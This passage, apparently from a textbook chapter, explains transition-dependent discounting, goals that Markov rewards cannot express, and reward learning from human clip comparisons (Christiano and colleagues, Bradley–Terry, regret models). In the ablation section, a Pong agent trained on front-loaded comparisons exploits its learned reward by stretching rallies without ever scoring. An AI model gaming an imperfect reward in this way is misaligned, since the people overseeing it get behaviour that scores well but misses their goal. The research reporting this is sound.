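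Applying the recursion repeatedly gives the utility of a whole history:

$$r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3) + \cdots$$

This is called transition-dependent discounting, and the familiar objectives are special cases of it. A constant factor below 1 gives the discounted return, a factor of 1 everywhere gives the plain sum (and, over long enough runs, the ranking by average reward), and a factor of 0 cuts off whatever follows, as at the end of an episode. The preferences determine the reward up to a positive scale factor, and they also determine the discount unless all histories are equally preferred. Adding a constant to every reward can change the goal, because it adds more to long histories than to short ones.

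In principle, one can recover both $r(t)$ and $\gamma(t)$ from preferences about very short histories. In the example, $r(t)$ is 2 and the utility of $t$ followed by $t$ is $r(t)(1 + \gamma(t)) = 3$, so $\gamma(t)$ is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm based on this calculation. It needs someone who can rank histories of one and two transitions and judge the exact odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst history is as good as each of the others.

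### Why one discount factor is too few

Pitis (2019) had already argued in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed $\gamma$ cannot represent every rational preference. In the paper's example, an agent walks for ever along a cliff with high, middle and low paths. It can drop down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Suppose the routes have the following utilities.

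| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 |
| High path for ever | 50 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 |
| From the middle, drop to the low path at once | 80 |
| One step along the middle, then drop to the low path | 70 |
| From the high path, drop to the middle and then to the low path | 70 |
| One step along the high path, then do the same | 60 |

With a fixed $\gamma$, a step along the middle path must earn $70 - 80\gamma$, because the step followed by a route worth 80 has a total utility of 70. By the same reasoning, a step along the high path must earn $60 - 70\gamma$. The reward for the middle path is larger by $10(1-\gamma)$, which is positive for any $\gamma < 1$. An agent with fixed discounting must therefore prefer staying on the middle path for ever to staying on the high path for ever, although their utilities are 0 and 50 respectively. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it would value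 them at −20 and −30.

Letting the discount vary solves the problem. Suppose a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Then one step along the middle path before the drop is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70, one step along the high path is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying on the high path for ever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

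Pitis shows that the utilities in the table are consistent with seven axioms of rational planning. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three require the agent to ignore actions it will never have the chance to take, to keep to its plans, and to give vanishing weight to the very distant future. This is compatible with Strotz's result that only a constant discount rate keeps people to their plans, because his result concerns weights that depend only on delay, while the weights here depend on what happens along the way.

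Pitis's axioms allow a discount factor above 1 on some steps. If an agent on the high path has a 50% chance of slipping to the middle path at each step, a factor of 1.2 for staying high still gives a finite utility of 182.5, because the agent is certain to slip eventually. Bowling and colleagues don't allow factors above 1.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result with an axiom that is easier to state. Memorylessness requires that the ranking of two futures not depend on the past they share. Together with the first four axioms, it gives a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition. For the multipliers all to be 1, as in a plain sum of rewards, preferences must also satisfy a stronger axiom, additivity, which implies that each part of a trajectory can be optimised separately. An even stronger axiom applies to goals such as winning at chess, where only the result matters,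 but not to gymnastics, where judges score the whole routine. Under this axiom, the utility of a trajectory is a number for its last state minus a number for its first.

For any fixed discount $\gamma$ below 1, Pitis can still construct a reward that makes the best policy optimal and gives it its true utility. The errors are in the utilities of the other policies. On the cliff, with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that never learned to reach the low path would drop from the high path to the middle and stay there, even though remaining on the high path would be better.

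### Goals that break the conditions

Some goals cannot be written as a sum of rewards because the reward for the latest step lacks information about the past. Adding that information to the state can solve this problem, but other goals cannot be written this way however much of the past the state includes.

| Goal | What it breaks | Whether a larger state repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Act correctly in a state the agent never reaches | The link between policies and histories | No |
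| Always move in the same direction, whichever it is | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
| Value each extra can less than the one before | Usually temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
| Maximise the mean return minus a penalty for variance | Independence and temporal γ-indifference | Only for the best policy |
| Keep the average risk of damage under a limit | Independence and continuity | No |
| Pursue values that resist comparison | Completeness | No |

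The first two come from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which defines tasks mainly in terms of behaviour. A designer might specify a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. For each kind of task, the paper gives cases that no Markov reward can capture.

In one case, an agent starts in the left of two states and takes an action that keeps it there. The designer accepts only a policy that would also take a particular action in the right-hand state. No reward can enforce this, because the agent never reaches that state, so acceptable and unacceptable policies produce the same histories. Extra memory doesn't help, for the same reason. Bowling and colleagues say the designer's preference violates their assumption that preferences between policies come from preferences between histories. If the designer worries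 that the agent might one day end up in the right-hand state, the obvious remedy is to start some runs there.

Skalse and Abate describe a related class of goals that depend on what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the starting point. A history of what the agent did may not show whether it could have gone back. A designer who knows the environment well can penalise states from which the agent cannot return, but that reward may be wrong in a different environment.

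In the other case, the agent must take different actions in two states, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so taking the same action twice is also optimal, even though the task forbids it. The task breaks the fifth axiom because the first action reverses the ranking of the second, and under that axiom an earlier step can only shrink or remove a preference. The task of always moving in the same direction on a grid fails for a similar reason. Including the earlier action in the state fixes the problem.

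Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. The check is fast, because a linear program either finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. In nearly all settings, some of the 200 sets they drew had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

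How much the state must grow depends on the goal. For the owner who wants six cans, adding a count that stops at six is enough. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a general method for tasks of fixed length. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whenever the same plan follows both, and remain so after any next step that is added to both. Under Haskell's axioms, the merged histories form the smallest enlarged state on which one can evaluate the preferences step by step. If every detail of the past matters to the goal, few histories merge and the state is nearly as large as the history itself.

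### Attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. A utility equal to the square root of the total produces this choice, since $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the gamble's expected utility is half of $\sqrt{11}$, or about 1.66. These preferences satisfy the first four axioms, but the first can adds 1 to utility and the tenth adds only about 0.16. Skalse and Abate prove that with a fixed discount factor, no Markov reward can express this sort of risk aversion, but a reward can express it if the state includes the running total.

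One form of risk aversion doesn't need the larger state if the discount can vary. With the utility $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, where $G$ is the undiscounted total and $\alpha$ sets the aversion to risk, a step that pays $g$ followed by history $h$ has utility

$$(1 - e^{-\alpha g}) + e^{-\alpha g}u(h).$$

This is Bowling and colleagues' recursion, with a discount of $e^{-\alpha g}$, which lies between 0 and 1 as long as no payment is negative.

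Penalising the variance of the return causes more trouble. In Bowling and colleagues' example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between an action that pays 0 and one that pays 1. Suppose the score is the mean of the return minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives a return of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first payment always gives a return of 1, which scores 1, so the best action depends on what the agent has already received. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and conclude that a larger state overcomes it.

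They are right about the best policy, but the score also violates independence. If we mix each option equally with a certain return of 2, the option that guaranteed a return of 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 2 and scores 0.75. The other becomes a quarter chance of 1 and a three-quarter chance of 2, and scores about 1.19. This reverses the ranking, so no utility function can reproduce the score's rankings, and no reward can either, however much information the state contains.

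### Limits, priorities and values that resist comparison

Suppose the robot's owner wants as many cans as possible, provided the chance of breaking a vase is at most 10%. Plan A brings five cans with a 10% risk, and plan B brings eight with a 20% risk, so A is better because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot follows its plan or stays at home, which brings no cans and no risk. Plan A then brings 2.5 cans on average with a 5% risk, and plan B brings four with a 10% risk. Both are within the limit, so B is better, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

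The goal also violates continuity. A third plan that brings three cans with no risk is worse than A but better than B, so continuity requires some gamble between A and B to be exactly as good. No such gamble exists, because any gamble that includes B exceeds the limit and is worse than the third plan, while A for certain is better.

A larger state can't fix this because the limit applies to an average over possible runs, and a state describes only the run the agent is in. A rule for each run, such as never breaking two vases, is easier to handle because the state can record how many have been broken. A limit on an average is probably the most troublesome exception in practice, because an owner who sets a limit on risk isn't obviously confused.

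The designer could subtract a fixed penalty for each broken vase instead, but the penalty that keeps the risk at 10% in one building may be too low in another. Skalse and Abate proved that if a Markov reward can express a goal that combines several rewards, then a sum of those rewards with fixed weights expresses the same goal. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, such as safety first and cans second, where no number of cans makes up for the slightest extra risk. It also excludes maximising the lowest-scoring objective. Suppose two offices want the same ten cans, and the aim is to make the smaller of their expected deliveries as large as possible. Sending everything to either office scores 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 5. Since the first two options are equally good, independence requires the coin toss to be no better than either.

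Completeness fails if some things are not comparable. *Three Dogmas* takes examples from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has questioned whether there is a common measure for values such as happiness and justice. Incomparability is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two careers should choose whichever one comes with an extra ten dollars, but for many people the extra money would bring them no closer to a decision. A reward function assigns numbers to both careers and so imposes a comparison, whatever the state includes.

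### Reward as a language for goals

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend a different claim, that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned openings and endgames from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Their claim could be true even if some goals could not be written as rewards, and they warn against confusing it with the reward hypothesis. They also say that rewards can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. The theorems support them on weighted combinations, but most risk-averse utilities need a larger state. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022)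 replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

*Three Dogmas* credits the reward hypothesis with much of the field's success and doesn't reject it. It advises checking whether the five axioms suit a goal before writing that goal as a reward, and considering other ways to describe the goal if they don't.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to the syntax of a language and preferences over policies to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that rank all policies alike express the same goal, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. Languages for goals differ in what they can express and in how easy they are to compute with. For example, strict priorities can express goals that Markov reward cannot, but Abel and Ho list them as unsuited to dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind the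 Bellman equation.

Bowling and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem in which the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does. For example, the owner of the can-collecting robot might see a vase fall behind the robot. The reward then depends on the owner's latest observation, but the robot receives only the number, which it may be unable to work out from its own sensors.

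## What changes when an overseer replaces the reward signal

In the designer's version of Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the owner still has to send the robot a number at every step. Christiano and colleagues removed that requirement. Their environment supplies observations but no reward. A human overseer watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which clip in each pair is better. A program looks for a reward function that would explain those choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises it.

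### Preferences generated by a reward function

A segment $\sigma$ is a run of $k$ consecutive steps, each made up of an observation and the agent's action in response. The notation $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the overseer prefers the first segment to the second. By Christiano and colleagues' definition, a reward function $r$ generates the overseer's preferences if $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ whenever

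$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(o^2_t, a^2_t).$$

The sum of the rewards within a segment is its partial return, so this overseer always prefers the larger partial return.

The condition is demanding because, in terms of the axioms in the previous section, it requires a discount of 1 on every step and a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action. The preferences of the owner who wants at least six cans don't meet it unless the robot can see how full the bin is. Christiano and colleagues relax the definition when one observation doesn't give enough information. In their experiments on Atari games, the reward depends on the last four frames. For harder cases, they suggest a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next.

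If researchers know a reward function that generates the preferences, they can use it to grade the agent. Ideally, the agent would score nearly as well as one trained on that reward directly. But the method is only useful in practice when nobody has such a function. Researchers can then only state the goal in ordinary language and ask people how well the agent's behaviour meets it. A high score on the learned reward doesn't show that the agent has met the goal, because the learned reward may be wrong.

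When an overseer replaces the reward signal, the program has to infer the reward from the overseer's choices, and there may be no reward function to find. If an overseer prefers clip A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits all three choices. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, that reinforcement learning theory assumes a fixed reward for each state and action, whereas people's preferences drift, for instance as they judge many examples in a row.

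The reward that the agent maximises also changes during training, because it is an estimate, $\hat r$, that the program keeps revising. The same action in the same state can earn different amounts at different points in training.

Feedback is scarce too. An Atari agent in these experiments trained for 50 million steps, while people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips. The overseers therefore saw about 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total, and the agent had to rely on the learned reward for the rest.

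### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total of $\hat r$. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that adjust the policy directly because these had worked well with changing rewards. But an agent that settles on one behaviour too early may not explore enough to benefit when the reward changes, so for the robotics tasks they adjusted the bonus the algorithm gives for keeping actions somewhat random.

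The second process picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to the overseer as clips of one to two seconds. The overseer can choose either clip, call it a tie or say "can't tell". The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

A thousand segments make 499,500 possible pairs, too many for anyone to judge, so it matters which ones the overseer sees. Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of the reward network, usually three, on different random samples of the answers. They then drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed the overseer the ones on which the copies disagreed most. Recent systems still limit the number of comparisons even when no person has to make them, as in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), where a model that handles both images and text compares clips of a robot arm.

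In the third process, the program fits the reward network to the answers so far. New answers change $\hat r$, which changes the agent's behaviour and so produces new kinds of clips to compare. For Atari, the program kept only the latest 3,000 answers so that judgements of recent behaviour had enough influence on the fit.

Most of the overseers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judging only by what they saw in it and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions bring their judgements closer to partial returns, but people may judge clips in other ways, and later researchers have proposed rival models of how they do so.

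The contractors also received guidance on each task, and some of it specified much of the reward. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to judge movement to the right first and use height only as a tiebreaker. Taken literally, this is a strict priority, which a sum of rewards generally cannot express, so the fitted reward can only approximate it by giving movement a much larger weight than height. For a robot arm that has to touch a target, the guidance was that being near for a while and then far is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. If the reward depends only on distance, matching this guidance requires a penalty that grows faster than the distance. With a squared penalty, for example, one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 give a total penalty of 4, while two steps at distance 1 give a total of 2.

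### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit a reward to choices, one needs a rule that links the two, which is called a preference model. Christiano and colleagues used one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, every item has a positive strength, and the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Taking the exponential of a segment's partial return as its strength gives

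$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the first segment's partial return minus the second's. Only the difference matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. An overseer who fits this model sometimes picks the worse segment, and does so more often when the two are close. The definition of preferences generated by a reward function leaves no room for such mistakes.

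Suppose the current reward estimates for the can-collecting robot are 2 for searching on a high battery, 1 for waiting and 0 for recharging. In clip A, the robot searches twice and then waits on a low battery, for a total of 5. In clip B, it recharges a low battery and then searches twice, for a total of 4. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the owner prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%.

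When the difference in reward is large enough, the formula gives a mistake almost zero probability. But people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the overseer answers at random, which changes the prediction to $0.9\hat P + 0.05$.

| Difference in partial return | Bradley–Terry | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
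| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% |

The program chooses $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)} \Bigl( \mu(1) \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Bigr).$$

Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the overseer chose the first segment, 0 if they chose the second and ½ for a tie, and $\mu(2)$ is $1 - \mu(1)$. Without the allowance for random answers, the robot's two clips add $-\log 0.731$, or about 0.31, to the loss if the owner picks A, and about 1.31 if the owner picks B. An unexpected answer adds more to the loss and so changes the estimate more, but the allowance limits this effect. If the owner picks the worse clip when the difference is 10, the loss is about 3 instead of 10, and the mistake barely changes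 the estimate.

An answer applies to the whole clip, but the program has to divide the credit among the steps. In the example, both clips contain two searches on a high battery. These cancel, so the answer is evidence only about whether waiting on a low battery earns more than recharging. Real clips rarely share frames, and it takes many comparisons to find out which moments mattered. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a weakness of the whole approach, because programs fit the reward to entire segments but then use it step by step, where its values are less reliable. PAWS instead updates the policy from scores for whole segments, and it did better than existing methods on simulated robots.

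The owner in this example ranks waiting above recharging, although the first section showed that a robot with a low battery and three steps to go should recharge. These are consistent because the clip shows only that recharging brings in no cans. The reinforcement learning algorithm has to learn what the robot can do with a full battery.

### Two treatments of time

The comparison formula has no discount factor. Suppose that in clip C the robot, with a high battery, waits once and then searches twice. Its partial return is 5, the same as clip A's, so the model predicts that the owner is equally likely to choose either. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's return would be 4.61 and C's 4.42, because A's waiting comes last. The predicted probability of choosing A would then rise to about 55%. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that leaving out discounting could be interpreted as modelling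 an overseer who doesn't care when things happen within a clip. They add that it would also be reasonable to include a discount factor or to infer the overseer's discount factor.

The algorithm that trains the policy does discount rewards, with $\gamma = 0.995$ for the robots and 0.99 for Atari. Discounting has little effect within a clip, because the robot clips last at most 60 steps and the last step still has a weight of about 0.74. But the effective horizons are 200 and 100 steps, much longer than any clip. Whoever sets $\gamma$ therefore decides how much a reward in ten seconds should count relative to a reward now, because the overseer can't express a preference about this by comparing clips of one or two seconds.

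The undiscounted sum is still standard. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses it with the same kind of loss. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also fits its rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, and it calls Christiano and colleagues' work foundational.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Most of Christiano and colleagues' experiments used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to grade it. For each task, they compared an agent trained on human answers with one trained on the real reward. They also trained agents on synthetic answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward.

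Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as running, swimming and balancing a pole, with 700 human comparisons for each. With 700 synthetic comparisons, the agents came close to those trained on the real reward on every task, although their training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward, before the reward itself arrived.

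Human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones, depending on the task. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human comparisons did clearly better. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this instruction was more useful than the similar bonus in the real reward.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on synthetic answers matched or nearly matched those trained on the real reward. On Seaquest and Qbert they came close to that level but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but never reached it. Human answers were usually about as good as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often comparable to a synthetic set 40% smaller. Contractors made mistakes and disagreed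 with each other. They also worked at uneven rates, so many of their answers could cover the same narrow range of situations.

The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it rarely receives any reward. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers did better than the one that learned from the score.

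These results are good evidence, with some reservations, that a few hours of comparisons can replace a reward signal. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, and the judge for two of the robotics tasks was one of the researchers. The contractors' guidance also came from people who knew the real reward.

The researchers then trained behaviours for which they had no reward function, giving the feedback themselves. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the Hopper robot could repeatedly do a backflip and land upright. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from another 800. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars for much of the time instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The evidence consists of videos because there was no reward function to score these behaviours.

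Christiano and colleagues estimated that the comparisons for an Atari run cost about $36 (five hours at the US minimum wage) and the computing about $25. They concluded that there was already little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further.

### What happened without each part of the method

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic answers, to find out which parts mattered. The most striking failure came when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, resulting in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

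The reward network had seen only the behaviour of an untrained agent. Such an agent presumably loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little about scoring. As the agent improved, it reached situations unlike those in the clips, where the network had little basis for its reward estimates. An overseer comparing clips throughout training would have seen the endless rallies and could have rated them below clips in which the agent scored. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

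Showing the overseer the pairs on which the reward networks disagreed most was not clearly better than choosing pairs at random, and on some tasks it was worse.

For the robots, the agent needed many more comparisons to do equally well when people compared single frames instead of clips. The network learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what they were looking at, however short the clip was, and beyond that point their judging time grew in proportion to its length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which judging time grew this way.

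The experimenters also tried fitting the network to the real total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. On the robotics tasks this worked much worse, even though exact totals contain more information than comparisons. The rewards probably varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In Atari, where the experimenters had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. People also found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

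### Keeping the task's own hints from the agent

The rule for ending an episode can still reveal information about a hidden reward. In the standard version of many robotics tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. If the learned reward is positive at most steps, a robot collects more of it by staying up, so it learns not to fall even if no overseer has ever judged a fall. If the learned reward is mostly negative, the robot does better to fall at once and end the episode. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't prevent either outcome, because adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which clip has the higher total.

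Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes. When a robot fell over, the episode continued and the robot received a penalty in the hidden reward, which the agent could learn about only through comparisons. Atari games still restarted when they ended, but the agent got no signal that it had lost a life or that a game was over. The researchers also covered the on-screen score, since a network could have read the reward directly from it.

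The researchers made one change for the overseers' sake, which was to remove the penalty for large joint forces from the standard robotics rewards. People can't see those forces in a video, so their comparisons couldn't teach the agent to avoid them. In general, an overseer who judges only by watching can't teach the agent about things that aren't visible.

### Learning from demonstrations and from scores

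People can also convey a goal by demonstrating it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function that makes an expert's behaviour optimal, or nearly so, and then trains an agent on it. This requires someone who can perform the task, and few people could steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own through a backflip. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out another difference. With demonstrations, the expert supplies all the trajectories and gives no feedback on what the agent does, so the agent can't improve on the expert. With comparisons, the agent supplies the trajectories and may come up with something better than the overseer could do. (Christiano and colleagues also relate their setup to assistance games, in which a person and a robot both act to maximise the person's reward,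 although here the person can only state preferences.)

A person can also score the agent's actions as they happen, and the agent treats the scores as its reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which the trainer gives +0.5 or −0.5, and silence counts as 0. The system learned useful policies when the trainer was consistent and worse ones when the trainer was not. The main obstacle for larger tasks is the human time required. Someone who scored one step per second would need more than a year and a half, without a break, to score the 50 million steps of one Atari run.

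Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduce TAMER, which fits a model $\hat H(s, a)$ to predict the score a trainer would give each action in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted score, without adding up future scores, which amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when scoring it, so the agent's looking ahead again would be unnecessary.

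The TAMER trainer's score is therefore closer to a value than to a reward. A trainer who understood the can-collecting robot would praise it for recharging a low battery, whereas one of Christiano and colleagues' overseers, judging only by the clip, would rate recharging below waiting. A TAMER trainer has to know which actions lead to good results later, but an overseer comparing clips only has to recognise good events when they happen.

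Knox and Stone expected human trainers to raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same action would earn a lower score than before. Zhang and colleagues describe a later method, COACH, that accounts for this by interpreting a score as how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

### Earlier work on preferences

Researchers had been training agents on preferences for several years before 2017, partly because some outcomes have no sensible numerical reward. Wirth and colleagues mention a simulated cancer treatment in which the patient's death should be avoided no matter what. Standard algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so researchers have to pick an arbitrary finite one. With preferences, an expert only has to say which of two courses of treatment went better.

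The early methods differ in what they learn from the answers. Wirth and colleagues describe a 2012 method by Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues in which the program tries each available action in a sample of states, following the current policy afterwards. The resulting trajectories show which action is better in each state. Without using a reward function, the program then trains a classifier for each pair of actions, and the classifiers vote on which action to take in a new state.

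Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also did without a reward signal. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever of two short trajectories is closer to what that policy would do. The program keeps a probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after every answer. Wilson and colleagues tested this with a simulated expert. Both trajectories in a pair started from the same state, which requires a simulator that can be set to any state.

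Christiano and colleagues borrowed the short clips but let them start anywhere. Wirth and colleagues noted that the overseer may then prefer a clip only because it starts from a better position, and they knew of no algorithm that could handle this. Rewards for individual steps offer a way around it. If a robot wins a comparison because it was already upright when the clip began, the reward network can learn that being upright is good, and the agent still has to learn how to get up.

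Some recent methods again skip the reward function. *SP3O* (2026) collects several evaluators' preferences between each pair of segments, estimates the difference in return from the share who prefer the first, and uses those estimates to improve the policy directly.

The closest forerunner of Christiano and colleagues' method is the work of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, who had swarms of robots in mind. An expert can tell whether a swarm is behaving well without being able to say what each robot should be rewarded for. The agent demonstrates a policy, and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The program describes each trajectory $u$ by the fraction of time the robot spent in each of a number of typical situations, and looks for weights $w$ such that

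$$\langle w, u_{\text{better}} \rangle - \langle w, u_{\text{worse}} \rangle \ge 1$$

for as many of the expert's answers as possible, with a penalty for any shortfall. The weight of a situation works as a reward for each step spent in it, so $\langle w, u \rangle$ is the trajectory's average reward per step. The agent then picks the next policy to demonstrate, taking into account how much the expert's answer is likely to help.

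A couple of dozen comparisons were enough for two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and the simulated cancer treatment. Christiano and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many, for much harder tasks and with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. But their overseers watched clips of a second or two instead of whole trajectories, so the human time rose less than tenfold.

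## What a human comparison measures

In their formula, Christiano and colleagues assume that overseers compare clips by partial return, the total reward within each clip. Suppose that a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one two-step clip the robot walks towards the goal, and in another it walks away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so under the formula an overseer is equally likely to choose either. Most people would presumably choose the first. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use an example like this to argue that people also care about things partial return leaves out, such as where the robot ends up.

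### Three ways to score a clip

An overseer who judges a clip of $k$ steps by its partial return, $\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t, a_t)$, only has to recognise how good or bad each step was, and can ignore what happened before or after the clip.

Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far the agent's actions fall short of the best available ones. Let $q_*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The optimal advantage of the action, $A_*(s,a) = q_*(s,a) - v_*(s)$, is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. Regret is the negated sum of these advantages:

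$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} A_*(s_t, a_t).$$

The overseer prefers the clip with less regret. Judging this exactly would require knowing how the environment works and what the best policy is.

If nothing depends on chance and there is no discounting, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = v_*(s_0) - \Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t,a_t) + v_*(s_k)\Bigr].$$

A clip's regret is the value of its starting position, minus the sum of the reward the agent earned and the value of the position it reached. The clip in which the robot walks towards the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the robot has taken two steps and needs another two to get back.

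Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the overseer's own estimate of what will follow:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_k).$$

The overseer needs an estimate $V$ of future reward, but $V$ can be wrong and need not assume that the agent will act optimally. Either score can replace partial return in the Bradley–Terry formula, with a minus sign for regret.

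### A scrape, a lottery ticket and a treasure

Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, a crash is imminent, but the car escapes with a scrape. In the other, the car starts safe and ends up heading for the wall, but the clip stops before it hits. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −10 and a crash has a reward of −1,000. Suppose also that the first car could not have done better and that the second can no longer stop in time.

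| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes with a scrape | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

The car that is about to crash scores better only on partial return. Regret and bootstrapped return agree here, but they can disagree when clips start from different positions. A car that is never in danger but brakes needlessly, losing 1 unit of reward, has a better bootstrapped return but a worse regret than the car with the scrape, because regret measures how well the car was driven and bootstrapped return measures how well things turned out. Wirth and colleagues worried that if clips can start anywhere, an overseer might favour one just because it starts from a better position, but an overseer who judges by regret doesn't do this.

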